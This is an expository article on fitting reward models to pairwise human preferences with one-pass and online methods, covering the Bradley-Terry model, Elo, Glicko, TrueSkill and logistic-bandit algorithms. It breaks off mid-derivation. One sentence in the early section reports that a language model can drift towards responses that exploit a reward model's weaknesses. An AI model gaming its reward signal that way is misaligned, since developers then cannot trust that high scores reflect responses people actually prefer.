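# One-pass and online estimation of reward models from pairwise human preferences

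## Pairwise comparisons, reward models and the cost of refitting

A reward model is a function that gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers of language models fit it to human choices between two responses, so that the responses people prefer get higher scores, and then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Paid annotators or users keep supplying new choices after the first fit, and developers usually refit the reward model on every choice gathered so far. One-pass methods instead update the current model with each new choice and then discard that choice. The main question is how much accuracy, if any, they lose by doing so.

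### How a choice becomes data

The setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps: training a language model that can follow users' questions, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and optimizing the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF is now one part of the training that follows pretraining, along with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It mostly shapes style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

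Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments on the answers of several language models. The prompt was "Do you know who the South African president is?" Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source because political positions can change. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. This comparison adds one entry to the dataset, consisting of the prompt, the two responses and a label $y$, which is 1 if the person chose the first response and 0 if they chose the second. The label doesn't record how strong the preference was or the reason for it. The person could have preferred GPT-4's answer for its correctness, caution or length, and only further comparisons can separate these reasons.

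Developers collect comparisons because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, especially for qualities such as tone, where no single answer is correct. The reward model scores responses in place of the annotator during reinforcement learning, when the language model produces far more responses than anyone could read. Liu and colleagues point out that a language model can drift towards responses that exploit the reward model's weaknesses, so training normally includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Fresh comparisons also help. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*, argue that a fixed dataset covers too few kinds of response, and that reward models fitted to it perform poorly on responses unlike those in it.

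### The Bradley-Terry model and linear scores

Fitting scores to choices requires an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model, which, according to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalized in 1952. Write $r(x,a)$ for the score of response $a$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers $a$ to $a'$ is

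$$P(a \succ a' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,a')\big), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Two options with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored option a 73% chance, and a gap of 5 gives it a 99.3% chance.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) sets out one way to derive this formula. Suppose a person perceives each response's score plus some random noise and picks the response with the higher total. If the noise terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the choice probabilities are exactly those above. The model assumes that one consistent ordering lies behind the noise, so it cannot represent preferences that run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

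The theory of one-pass estimation mostly adds a second assumption, that the score is linear in known features:

$$r(x,a) = \phi(x,a)^\top \theta .$$

The feature vector $\phi(x,a)$ is a list of $d$ numbers describing the prompt and response, and $\theta$ is the list of weights to learn. Li and colleagues suggest removing the last layer of a pretrained language model and using the remaining network's output as $\phi$. The weights $\theta$ then replace the removed layer. In their experiments, $d$ is 4,096. The features stay fixed while $\theta$ is learned, which is a restriction because developers often train all of a reward model's parameters together.

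The difference between the two scores is $z^\top\theta$, where $z = \phi(x,a) - \phi(x,a')$ is the feature difference. The probability of choosing $a$ is therefore $\sigma(z^\top\theta)$, so the model is ordinary logistic regression with $z$ as the input.

### The loss for one comparison

The standard loss is the negative log of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

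$$\ell(\theta) = -y\log\sigma(z^\top\theta) - (1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(z^\top\theta)\big).$$

Its derivatives are short because the slope of the logistic function is $\dot\sigma = \sigma(1-\sigma)$. With $s = z^\top\theta$, the first term contributes $-y(1-\sigma(s))$ to the derivative in $s$ and the second contributes $(1-y)\sigma(s)$. They add up to $\sigma(s) - y$. Since $s$ changes with $\theta$ at rate $z$, the gradient and the second derivative are

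$$g(\theta) = \big(\sigma(z^\top\theta) - y\big)\,z, \qquad \nabla^2\ell(\theta) = \dot\sigma(z^\top\theta)\, z z^\top .$$

The gradient is the prediction error times the feature difference $z$. Suppose the model gave the first response a 90% chance. If the person chooses it, the error is only −0.1 and the weights barely need to change; if the person chooses the other, the error is 0.9. The second derivative does not contain $y$, so a comparison adds the same curvature whichever response wins. This curvature is never negative, so the loss is convex and any local minimum is also a global one. The curvature is zero in every direction perpendicular to $z$, so one comparison gives information about the weights only along $z$.

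Comparisons can only ever reveal differences between scores. Take any reward function and add to it an amount $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt but not on the response. Then

$$\big(r(x,a)+c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,a')+c(x)\big) = r(x,a)-r(x,a'),$$

so every predicted probability, and therefore the whole loss, stays the same. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, use this argument to show that no amount of preference data can tell the two reward functions apart. In the linear model, any feature with the same value for both responses, such as the length of the prompt, cancels out of $z$, and its weight is unlearnable. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself. Fixing the score of one reference response removes the ambiguity, as Zeng and colleagues note, and Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, simply leave the constant term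 out of the model.

### The full refit

Given $t$ comparisons, the standard estimate of $\theta$ minimizes the sum of their losses, usually with a small penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ on large weights. Without the penalty, the estimate grows without bound whenever some set of weights predicts every choice correctly, because doubling those weights always lowers the loss further. Fang and colleagues give the simplest case, a competitor that has won every match.

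Leaving the penalty aside, the minimum lies where the gradients cancel:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} \big(\sigma(z_i^\top\theta) - y_i\big)\,z_i = 0 .$$

This equation has no closed-form solution, because $\theta$ sits inside a logistic function in every term. If the model predicted $z_i^\top\theta$ directly, as in least squares, the equation would rearrange to $\big(\sum z_i z_i^\top\big)\theta = \sum y_i z_i$. One could then keep two running sums and delete the data without affecting the estimate. The logistic function prevents this rearrangement. As Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2022) write in *Jointly Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, the maximum-likelihood estimate "cannot be updated recursively", so refitting requires the stored comparisons.

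Refitting also takes several passes over the past comparisons, because the solver improves its estimate step by step and each step requires the gradient of all $t$ losses. Li and colleagues count about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps to get within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. They set $\varepsilon$ to $1/t$ so that the solver's error does not dominate the statistical error. The computation at round $t$ is then of order $t\log t$, and memory grows in proportion to $t$.

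Fang and colleagues list 160,000 comparisons for HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset. Ignoring constant factors, the last refit at that size computes about 1.9 million single-comparison gradients to incorporate one new choice, which is 160,000 multiplied by its natural logarithm of about 12. Refitting after every choice would take around 150 billion gradients in total, compared with 160,000 for a method that computes one gradient per choice.

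That figure overstates the saving for anyone who does not need a current model after every comparison. A single fit at the end takes on the order of $T\log T$ computation for $T$ comparisons, which Li and colleagues average to $\log T$ per comparison. Refitting after large batches takes more computation than a single fit but less than refitting after every comparison. The case for avoiding refits is strongest when the model must stay up to date throughout, for example because it decides which responses to show next, or when the device running it has little memory.

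### One-pass and online

A one-pass update computes the new estimate from the current estimate, a summary of fixed size and the newest comparison, then discards that comparison. It takes the same time and memory at round ten million as at round ten. Elo ratings in chess are the best-known example. The summary can still be large. Some one-pass methods keep a $d \times d$ matrix, which for 4,096 features holds about 16.8 million numbers, as many as 4,096 stored feature differences. Such a method uses less memory than storing every comparison only when there are more than 4,096 comparisons.

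"Online" is a looser term, which in RLHF usually refers to how the data is collected. Chen and colleagues call RLHF offline when only a pre-collected dataset is available and online when developers can gather more comparisons as they go. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes the typical online loop: train the reward model on the preference dataset, update the language model to score well, then sample new pairs of responses from the updated model. The developer can still refit the reward model on the full history each time, and Li and colleagues describe this as the normal practice.

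Here, online *estimation* means revising the model as data arrive, whether or not the old data are stored. Refitting the model to all the data after every vote is online but not one-pass. One can also run a one-pass update offline, going through a fixed archive in order.

### Kappa, and why a near-certain choice teaches little

The slope $\dot\sigma$ scales the second derivative, so it determines how much curvature a comparison adds. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) notes that the slope peaks at 0.25 when two items have equal scores and approaches zero as the gap between the scores grows. Its inverse is $1/\dot\sigma(s) = 2 + e^{s} + e^{-s}$, which gives the following values.

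| Score gap | Chance that the higher-scored response wins | Slope | One over the slope | Comparisons needed to match one at gap 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 9.5 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 150 | 38 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 22,028 | 5,507 |

The last column assumes the same feature difference in every row.

The constant $\kappa$ is one over the smallest slope possible for any pair of responses and any weights the assumptions allow. It is 4 if the largest possible gap is 0, about 150 if the gap is 5, and about 22,000 if it is 10. Doubling a large gap roughly squares $\kappa$. Li and colleagues assume that feature vectors have length at most $L$ and the weight vector has length at most $B$, so the gap cannot exceed $2BL$ and $\kappa \le 2 + e^{2BL} + e^{-2BL}$. Because $\kappa$ is a worst case fixed in advance,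 a dataset of nearly even choices has the same $\kappa$ as a dataset of nearly certain ones, provided the assumptions allow the same gaps.

A comparison whose outcome is nearly certain provides little information about the size of the reward gap. Shen and colleagues offer the analogy of a chess world champion playing a beginner, where the result reveals hardly anything about the strength of either. Out of 1,000 comparisons, the better response should win about 993 times if the gap is 5 and 998 times if it is 6. Telling a gap of 0 from a gap of 1 is far easier, since the expected counts are 500 and 731. An upset would be informative, but at a gap of 5 upsets happen less than once in a hundred comparisons.

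Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. For one Bradley-Terry label with choice probability $q$, the information about the score gap is $q(1-q)$, which is also the slope of the choice probability as a function of the gap. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) extends the formula to inattentive annotators, whose choices respond to only a fraction of the true gap. The maximum information is then multiplied by the square of that fraction, so it falls to a quarter when annotators respond to half the gap.

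A comparison adds $q(1-q)\,zz^\top$ to the information about $\theta$, so it is more useful when the two responses are close in reward but differ a good deal in their features. Shen and colleagues recommend looking for pairs with both properties.

### Curvature, confidence sets and regret

The curvature matrix adds up these contributions:

$$H_t = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \dot\sigma(z_i^\top\theta)\, z_i z_i^\top .$$

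The matrix measures how much is known in each direction, and the regularization term $\lambda I$ keeps it invertible before any data arrive. The slopes depend on $\theta$, and methods differ in which value of $\theta$ they use to evaluate them. A full refit can recompute every slope at the latest estimate, while a one-pass update has to fix each slope when its comparison arrives.

Suppose there are two features, politeness and detail, with $\lambda = 1$. Annotators judge 100 pairs in which the first response is one unit more polite and equally detailed. If the true weight on politeness is close to 0, each choice is nearly even and adds 0.25 to the politeness entry of $H$, which rises from 1 to 26. If the true weight is 5, the more polite response almost always wins, so each choice adds 0.0066 and the entry reaches about 1.7. The detail entry stays at 1 in both cases because no pair differed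 in detail.

A confidence set turns this into a statement about error. It is a region around the estimate $\hat\theta$ that contains the true weights with a stated probability, say 95%, and here it takes the form

$$\big\{\theta : (\theta-\hat\theta)^\top H_t\, (\theta-\hat\theta) \le R^2\big\}.$$

In the example this set is an ellipse. It extends $R$ from the centre in the direction of detail. In the direction of politeness it extends $R/\sqrt{26}$, about $0.2R$, when the choices were nearly even, and about $0.78R$ when they were nearly certain. The radius $R$ comes from a proof, and much of the theory is about making it smaller. A learner can use the set to choose pairs whose relative scores are still uncertain, or to avoid relying on a response whose score might be high by chance because the data are sparse.

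The example also shows how $\kappa$ enters the guarantees. A proof that does not track individual slopes has to use the smallest allowed slope, $1/\kappa$, for every comparison. If the assumptions permit gaps up to 10, the 100 nearly even choices then count for 0.0045 in total instead of the 25 they supplied.

Regret is the total reward a system loses, over all rounds, by not choosing the best option every time. Li and colleagues consider a system that shows a user two responses per round. The regret for each round is the best response's score minus the average score of the two shown. If the best response scores 2 and the system shows responses scoring 2 and 1, the round adds 0.5. Without any improvement, regret would reach 500 after 1,000 such rounds, but if the system learns, the total should grow more and more slowly.

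Faury and colleagues study the logistic bandit, in which a learner repeatedly picks one option and sees a yes or a no. The probability of a yes is the logistic function of a linear score. They measure regret as lost probability of a yes rather than lost score. This matters when comparing results, because picking an option that scores 9 over one that scores 10 loses a full point of score but less than 0.0001 in probability.

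## Elo ratings and single gradient steps, from the 1960s to the 2010s

The first widely used one-pass estimator for comparisons was the chess rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo developed in 1959. According to *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025), the US Chess Federation introduced it in the early 1960s and the World Chess Federation followed in the 1970s. The system stores one rating per player. After a game, the winner takes points from the loser, the new ratings replace the old ones, and the system can discard the result.

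For players A and B with ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the system first predicts A's chance of winning,

$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}},$$

and then moves both ratings by the same amount in opposite directions:

$$R_A \leftarrow R_A + K(y-p), \qquad R_B \leftarrow R_B - K(y-p).$$

Here $y$ is 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. The constant $K$ sets the size of the adjustment and is typically between 10 and 40 in chess (Cortez and Tossounian, 2024, *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*). Suppose a player rated 1200 beats one rated 1100. The predicted probability of that win was 0.64, so with $K = 32$ the winner gains $32 \times 0.36$, or about 11.5 points. If the higher-rated player had been beaten instead, they would have lost about 20.5 points.

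### The update as a gradient step

Elo thought the logic of the rule "evident without algebraic demonstration", a remark quoted by Király and Qian (2017), in *Modelling Competitive Sports*. The algebra is short all the same, and both they and Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, write it out. Let $\theta$ hold one strength per player, and let $z$ have a 1 in A's place, a −1 in B's and zeros elsewhere. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss for this game is $(\sigma(z^\top\theta)-y)\,z$, so one gradient step of size $\eta$ gives

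$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\big(y-\sigma(z^\top\theta)\big)\,z .$$

Only the entries for A and B change. Chess ratings are these strengths multiplied by $400/\ln 10$, about 173.7, so $K = 173.7\,\eta$, and $K=32$ corresponds to a step size of about 0.18. Unlike a full refit, Elo's rule takes a single step using only the newest game, so it is stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size.

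The derivation also works when $z$ is the feature difference between two responses instead of standing for players. The same formula then updates a linear reward model, with time and memory proportional to the number of features $d$.

Elo's system counts a draw as $y = 1/2$ but doesn't specify the probability of a draw. Szczecinski and Djebbi found a probability model under which Elo's update is still a gradient step on the log-likelihood: A wins with probability $\sigma^2$, loses with probability $(1-\sigma)^2$ and draws with probability $2\sigma(1-\sigma)$. Under this model, two equal players would draw half their games, but Király and Qian report that only about a fifth of all English Premier League matches end in a draw. Szczecinski and Djebbi therefore add a parameter for the frequency of draws.

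### What a fixed step costs and buys

Elo ratings depend on the order of the games. If two players start at 1500 with $K=32$ and win one game each, the first winner rises to 1516 after the first game and the other player drops to 1484. The first winner then has a predicted 54.6% chance of winning the second game, so losing it lowers their rating by 17.5 points instead of 16. The first winner ends near 1498.5 and the other near 1501.5. A full refit ignores the order of the games and gives both players the same rating. For this reason *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which discusses ratings of language models, recommends a Bradley-Terry fit whenever the full history is available.

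A larger problem is that the estimate never settles. If two equally strong players play only each other, the gap between their ratings can be approximated by treating the logistic curve as a straight line, which it almost is near a gap of zero. With $K=32$, an existing gap shrinks by about 9% per game on average, so it halves in about 7 games. But chance wins and losses keep reopening it, and its long-run standard deviation is about 76 points. Reducing $K$ to 8 roughly halves the standard deviation, to about 37 points, but roughly quadruples the time an old error takes to halve, to about 30 games.

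Cortez and Tossounian prove that, for any number of players with fixed skills and random pairings, Elo ratings converge exponentially fast to a probability distribution, not to a point. For small $K$, the average distance between ratings and true skills is at most of order $\sqrt{K}$.

In equilibrium, the average rating is also slightly wrong, even though the predicted win probabilities are right on average. This is because the logistic function that converts rating differences into probabilities is nonlinear. In Cortez and Tossounian's simulations of two players, the ratings exaggerated the gap between the stronger and the weaker one.

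The prediction side of this holds far more generally, as Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025), in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, show. Each game changes a player's rating by $K$ times the difference between the result and the prediction, so over many games

$$\text{total rating change} = K \times (\text{actual wins} - \text{predicted wins}).$$

A player who has risen by 160 points with $K=32$ has won 5 more games than predicted. Over 1,000 games, that is an average error of half a percentage point. Since ratings grow slowly compared with the number of games, each player's average error goes to zero. This holds however the results arise, including when players improve and when opponents are chosen in any order.

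This guarantee is weak, however. Rock, paper and scissors should all have the same Elo rating, and *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) points out that the system then predicts a 50% chance of winning for every pairing. Each does win half its games, but the predictions are useless for individual games. Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that a method can have zero average error in this sense even if its loss never approaches that of the best fixed parameters.

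A fixed step lets ratings follow changes in players' strength. Szczecinski and Djebbi note that the full refit assumes constant strengths, whereas real players train, age and tire. With a fixed step, old games gradually lose their influence, so a player's rating soon reflects an improvement, even after a thousand earlier games.

### Shrinking steps and averaging

If the strengths are constant, the step size should shrink as games accumulate. In the simplest case, the running mean, moving the current mean towards the $t$-th observation by $1/t$ of the difference gives the exact average without storing past data. For losses with curvature of at least $\mu$, the usual step size is $1/(\mu t)$. The estimate then settles, but after 10,000 games each new one barely moves it, so it tracks changing skills poorly.

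The schedule also requires a good guess of $\mu$. With steps of $c/t$, a starting error in a direction with curvature $\mu$ shrinks roughly like $t^{-c\mu}$. If $c\mu$ is 1, a thousand games reduce it a thousandfold. If $c\mu$ is 0.05, a million games only halve it. This is a risk with the logistic loss, because its curvature is very small when an outcome is nearly certain.

Another remedy is to keep the fixed step and report the average of the ratings over time, which takes one more stored number per player. Averaging removes most of the random movement but not the bias, so the step still has to be small. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, worked out how small. For $n$ players with true strengths $\theta$ and an average $\bar\theta$ over $t$ games, they prove that with high probability

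$$\frac1n\|\bar\theta-\theta\|^2 \le \frac{C e^{4M}}{\lambda n}\left(\eta + \frac{(\log n)^2}{\lambda t}\right).$$

The $\eta$ in the bracket comes from the bias, and the other term comes from random variation. $M$ is the largest absolute value allowed for a strength, $C$ is a constant, and $\lambda$ measures how quickly information about one pair of players spreads to the rest. Setting $\eta$ to about $(\log n)^2/(\lambda t)$ balances the two terms, and the squared error falls like $1/t$. To choose that step size, one has to know roughly how many games will be played.

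This bound matches, up to a logarithmic factor, the one Hajek, Oh and Xu had proved for a full maximum-likelihood fit. A method can therefore use each game only once and still have nearly the same guaranteed rate of convergence. Both bounds are upper limits on error, so they don't show that the two methods are equally accurate in practice.

The result requires fairly strong assumptions: the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, skills never change, and the pairings come from a fixed random schedule that ignores current ratings, unlike the matchmaking on most gaming sites. The proof also caps every rating at $\pm M$ and leaves the earliest games out of the average. Real systems usually have no cap, though in simulations with true strengths between −1 and 1, the largest rating stayed below 1.75 over 50,000 games. The factor $e^{4M}$ is roughly $\kappa^2$. For strengths within 400 chess points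 of the average it is 10,000, so the bound is useful for its rate but not for predicting the error. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti leave open whether one can prove a similar result for changing skills.

### Glicko and TrueSkill

Elo's rule uses the same $K$ for a newcomer as for a player with a thousand games. It treats all ratings as equally precise, which Glickman (2000) calls the system's "fundamental weakness" in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*. His earlier Glicko system, from the 1990s, adds a ratings deviation for each player, which is the standard deviation of a bell-shaped belief about that player's strength. Glickman (1999) explains in *Parameter Estimation in Large Dynamic Paired Comparison Experiments* that a full likelihood analysis was too cumbersome to run regularly for tens of thousands of chess players, so he derived an approximation that needs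 no iteration.

For a single game, on the logistic scale, the rule for a player with strength $\theta$ and variance $v$ is

$$\frac1{v_{\text{new}}} = \frac1v + g^2p(1-p), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + v_{\text{new}}\,g\,(y-p).$$

The factor $g$ lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the opponent's strength is more uncertain. The predicted chance $p$ also allows for that uncertainty. Apart from $g$, the update is Elo's with step size $v_{\text{new}}$. The first equation adds the slope of the logistic function to the inverse variance, just as each comparison adds to the curvature matrix $H$.

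If the winner of the earlier game is a newcomer with a deviation of 350 points and the loser is an established player with a deviation of 30, the newcomer gains about 131 points and their deviation drops to 252. The loser drops only 1.4 points, because losing to someone of unknown strength is weak evidence about one's own strength. If the winner's deviation had also been 30, the gain would have been 1.8 points. Elo's 11.5-point update is therefore too small for the newcomer and too large for the established player.

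If only game results changed $v$, it would fall roughly in proportion to one over the number of games, and the step would shrink with it. Glicko also increases $v$ as time passes, so the step stays large enough to follow changes in a player's skill and grows again after a long absence.

*TrueSkill*, published by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel in 2006, applies the same idea to online games with teams and more than two sides. It starts with a Gaussian belief about each player's skill and assumes that performance in a game varies around that skill with Gaussian noise. The exact belief after a game is no longer Gaussian, so TrueSkill replaces it with a Gaussian that has approximately the same mean and variance. This becomes the starting belief for the next game, so the system can discard the game's result.

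"TrueSkill: A Bayesian Skill Rating System" compared TrueSkill with Elo at $K=24$ on thousands of games from the test phase of Halo 2. In one-against-one games, TrueSkill predicted the wrong winner 32.4% of the time and Elo 33.2%. TrueSkill's error rate was about 1.3 percentage points lower than Elo's in games with eight separate players and in large-team games, but slightly higher in small-team games. The advantage was clearer for new players. For two of the top players in the eight-player games, TrueSkill ratings reached the players' level after about 10 games, while Elo ratings were still slowly approaching it. Two examples don't establish an average, but a step size that starts large should produce this result.

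Refitting ratings to all past games uses information that one-pass systems miss, even when they track uncertainty. Suppose A beats B, and B then beats a series of strong players. A refit raises A's rating because B's later wins suggest that B was already strong when A won. Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill have already processed A's win and cannot revise its effect. Coulom's Whole-History Rating instead fits every player's strength over time to all past games. In his experiments it predicted results better than Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill, and adding a game took less than a thousandth of a second, so keeping the data was practical and worthwhile on the kind of game server he studied.

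### Why one step size is not enough

Tracking uncertainty separately for each player can also miss what the data leave unknown. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti simulated two leagues of 20 players, with one league stronger by 1 on the logistic scale. Players could face anyone in their own league, but only one pair could play across leagues. If all 381 possible pairings are equally likely, a cross-league game happens on average once in 381 games.

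Games within a league only move points between its members, so the average gap between the leagues can change only in cross-league games. In the simulation, which uses a step size of 0.1 and starts all ratings at zero, each cross-league game at first widens the estimated gap by about 0.0023 on average. About 52 of the first 20,000 games are cross-league, and after them the estimated gap is only about 0.12. The small steps leave most of the information in those 52 results unused, whereas a full refit could use them to estimate the gap with a standard error of about 0.3.

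Making the step 20 times larger would fix the gap between leagues but ruin the ratings within them, since it corresponds to a $K$ of about 350. Using a separate step size for each player wouldn't solve the problem either. Each player has played about 1,000 games by then, so every diagonal entry of $H$ is about 250, and Glicko would assign every rating a low uncertainty. But the curvature is only about 1 in the direction that raises one league's ratings and lowers the other's. Computing that curvature requires the off-diagonal entries of $H$, which Glicko and TrueSkill do not store.

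Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti propose scheduling more cross-league games, and in their simulations the error then fell much faster. A developer using preferences that users have already supplied can't do that. Features of responses can be just as unevenly observed. For example, politeness might differ in nearly every pair, but the correctness of a date in only one in a thousand. Near-certain choices have a similar effect.

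The alternative is to let the step depend on direction. A second-order update replaces $\eta$ with the inverse of the curvature matrix:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - H^{-1} g(\theta).$$

The update takes short steps in directions where earlier comparisons have supplied a lot of information and longer steps where they have supplied little. It uses past comparisons only through $H$, so it can still be one-pass, but it must store a $d\times d$ matrix instead of one or two numbers per feature. The online Newton step is the best-known method of this kind.

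## Logistic bandits from 2010 to 2021: fast estimates or tight ones

Much of the theory of second-order one-pass updates for preference data comes from research on logistic bandits. A bandit algorithm has to keep its estimate current and quantify the estimate's uncertainty, and it may have very little time per round. By 2021, some methods used constant computation per round and others had nearly optimal regret, but no method achieved both.

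### A comparison as a bandit round

In a logistic bandit, the learner tries an option with feature vector $x$ and gets a yes with probability $\sigma(x^\top\theta)$. An advertising system, for example, picks an advertisement and sees whether the user clicks. Analyses usually assume that $x$ has length at most 1 and $\theta$ has length at most a known number $S$, so the score $x^\top\theta$ always lies between $-S$ and $S$.

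Let the option be a pair of responses, described by the feature difference $z$. The chance that a person prefers the first response is $\sigma(z^\top\theta)$, so the observation model, loss, gradient and curvature are the same as before, with $z$ in place of $x$. An estimator or confidence set for logistic bandits therefore works for comparisons after rescaling, with the largest possible score gap in place of $S$. The guarantees still hold when a system chooses each pair based on earlier answers, because bandit learners choose their options that way too.

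The bandit rule for choosing options does not carry over to pairwise preferences. A bandit learner looks for the option most likely to produce a yes, and with pairs that would be an excellent response matched with a terrible one. A system meant to show good responses needs a different rule and its own regret analysis, which work on dueling bandits studies. The results below matter for reward models mainly for what they establish about estimation. From here on, $z$ stands for the features of whatever the learner tried, whether an option or a pair.

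### GLM-UCB: refit, then choose optimistically

Filippi, Cappé and colleagues, in *Parametric Bandits*, published in 2010, gave the first algorithm for this problem, GLM-UCB. Each round starts with a full refit, which gives an estimate $\hat\theta$. The learner then picks the option with the largest value of

$$\sigma(z^\top\hat\theta) + \rho_t\sqrt{z^\top V_t^{-1} z}, \qquad V_t = \sum_{i<t} z_i z_i^\top .$$

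The first term is the estimated chance of a yes. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, with a multiplier $\rho_t$ that grows slowly. If the options have no features in common, the square root equals $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the learner has tried the option, so it is a tenth after 100 tries. If the options share features, trying one also lowers the bonus of similar ones. The regret bound therefore depends on the number of features $d$ and not on the number of options.

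To guarantee low regret, the bonus has to be at least as large as the estimation error. Write $\theta^*$ for the true weights and $\varepsilon_i = y_i - \sigma(z_i^\top\theta^*)$ for the random part of each label. At the refit the gradients cancel, which gives

$$\sum_i \big(\sigma(z_i^\top\hat\theta)-\sigma(z_i^\top\theta^*)\big)z_i = \sum_i \varepsilon_i z_i .$$

Each difference on the left equals $z_i^\top(\hat\theta-\theta^*)$ multiplied by an average slope of the logistic function between the two scores. To bound $\hat\theta-\theta^*$, Filippi and colleagues replaced all these slopes with the smallest one allowed, $1/\kappa$. They then converted the error in scores back into an error in probability using the largest slope, 1/4. The bonus therefore contains a factor of $\kappa/4$, and the regret bound is of order $\kappa d\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

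That factor can make the bound useless. Suppose $\kappa$ is 1,000, a typical value when users click on one advertisement in a thousand, and there are $d = 10$ features. Regret cannot exceed $T$, since each round adds at most 1, but $\kappa d\sqrt T$ is larger than $T$ until $T$ reaches 100 million.

The theoretical bonus also performed poorly in preliminary experiments. Filippi and colleagues suggested a smaller one, in which $\kappa$ appears only under a square root. They had no proof for it and based it on an approximation for large samples drawn from a fixed distribution. To test it, they grouped forest survey data into 32 clusters with 11 features each and tried to find the cluster with the highest share of spruce and fir. Over 10,000 rounds, GLM-UCB had much lower regret than both a method that ignored the features and one that explored at random a tenth of the time. The logistic model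 did not hold exactly for these data, so the method tolerated some misspecification.

### The online Newton step

Later researchers used the online Newton step, which Hazan, Agarwal and Kale published in 2007, to avoid refitting every round. The original version keeps a running sum of gradient products, $A \leftarrow A + gg^\top$, and moves the weights by a multiple of $-A^{-1}g$. If the new weights fall outside the allowed region, it replaces them with the nearest allowed point, measuring distance with $A$.

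The method uses the sum of $gg^\top$ in place of the curvature. For the logistic loss, each comparison's $gg^\top$ and curvature are both multiples of $zz^\top$. If the model gave probability $q$ to the outcome that occurred, the multiple is $(1-q)^2$ for $gg^\top$ and $q(1-q)$ for the curvature. The ratio of curvature to squared gradient is therefore $q/(1-q)$, the model's odds for that outcome. When an item wins despite scoring 5 lower than its opponent, the squared gradient is 0.99 but the curvature is only 0.0066, so the ratio is about $e^{-5}$. The method requires a lower bound on this ratio that holds for every possible outcome, and with scores up to $S$ that bound is $e^{-S}$.

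Hazan, Koren and Levy (2014), in *Logistic Regression*, studied the total extra loss compared with the best fixed weights. The guarantee for the online Newton step is of order $e^{S}d\log T$, while the guarantee for plain gradient descent is $S\sqrt T$. For $S=10$ and a million rounds, the first is about 300,000 times $d$ and the second is 10,000, so the online Newton step has the worse guarantee unless $T$ is far larger.

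They also proved that no method which commits to a bounded weight vector each round can do much better on arbitrary data. With two or more features, such a method's extra loss is at least of order $\sqrt{ST}$ in the worst case, as long as $T$ is not exponentially large in $S$. But the data in their hard cases need not come from a logistic model. In bandit theory and the Bradley-Terry model, the labels do follow the logistic function, so this result did not rule out a better one-pass method for comparisons.

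### OL2M and GLOC

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2015), in *Online Stochastic Linear Optimization under One-bit Feedback*, adapted the online Newton step to logistic bandits in an algorithm called OL2M. Jun, Bhargava and Nowak (2017), in *Scalable Generalized Linear Bandits*, followed with GLOC, which also covers other kinds of feedback. Apart from constants, both use the update

$$A_t = A_{t-1} + z_t z_t^\top, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - c\,A_t^{-1} g_t(\theta_t),$$

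followed by a projection if the weights have become too long. The multiplier $c$ is $\kappa$ in GLOC and between two and four times $\kappa$ in OL2M. The matrix no longer depends on the labels, which simplifies the proofs.

If every comparison added only the smallest allowed curvature, $1/\kappa$, the curvature matrix $H$ would be $A/\kappa$ and its inverse $\kappa A^{-1}$. The update is thus a Newton step that treats every choice as nearly certain. With one feature and scores up to 5, $\kappa$ is about 150. After 100 nearly even choices with $z=1$, $A$ grows from 1 to 101, and another such choice moves the weight by $150\times0.5/101$, or about 0.74. With the actual curvature, which is 26, the step would be 0.02.

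The proof for OL2M needs this pessimism at one particular point. Let $D_t$ be the squared distance between the estimate and the true weights, measured with a scaled version of $A$. Zhang and colleagues show that

$$D_{t+1} \le D_t - \tfrac{\eta\beta}{2}\,a_t + 2\eta\, b_t + \eta^2 u_t .$$

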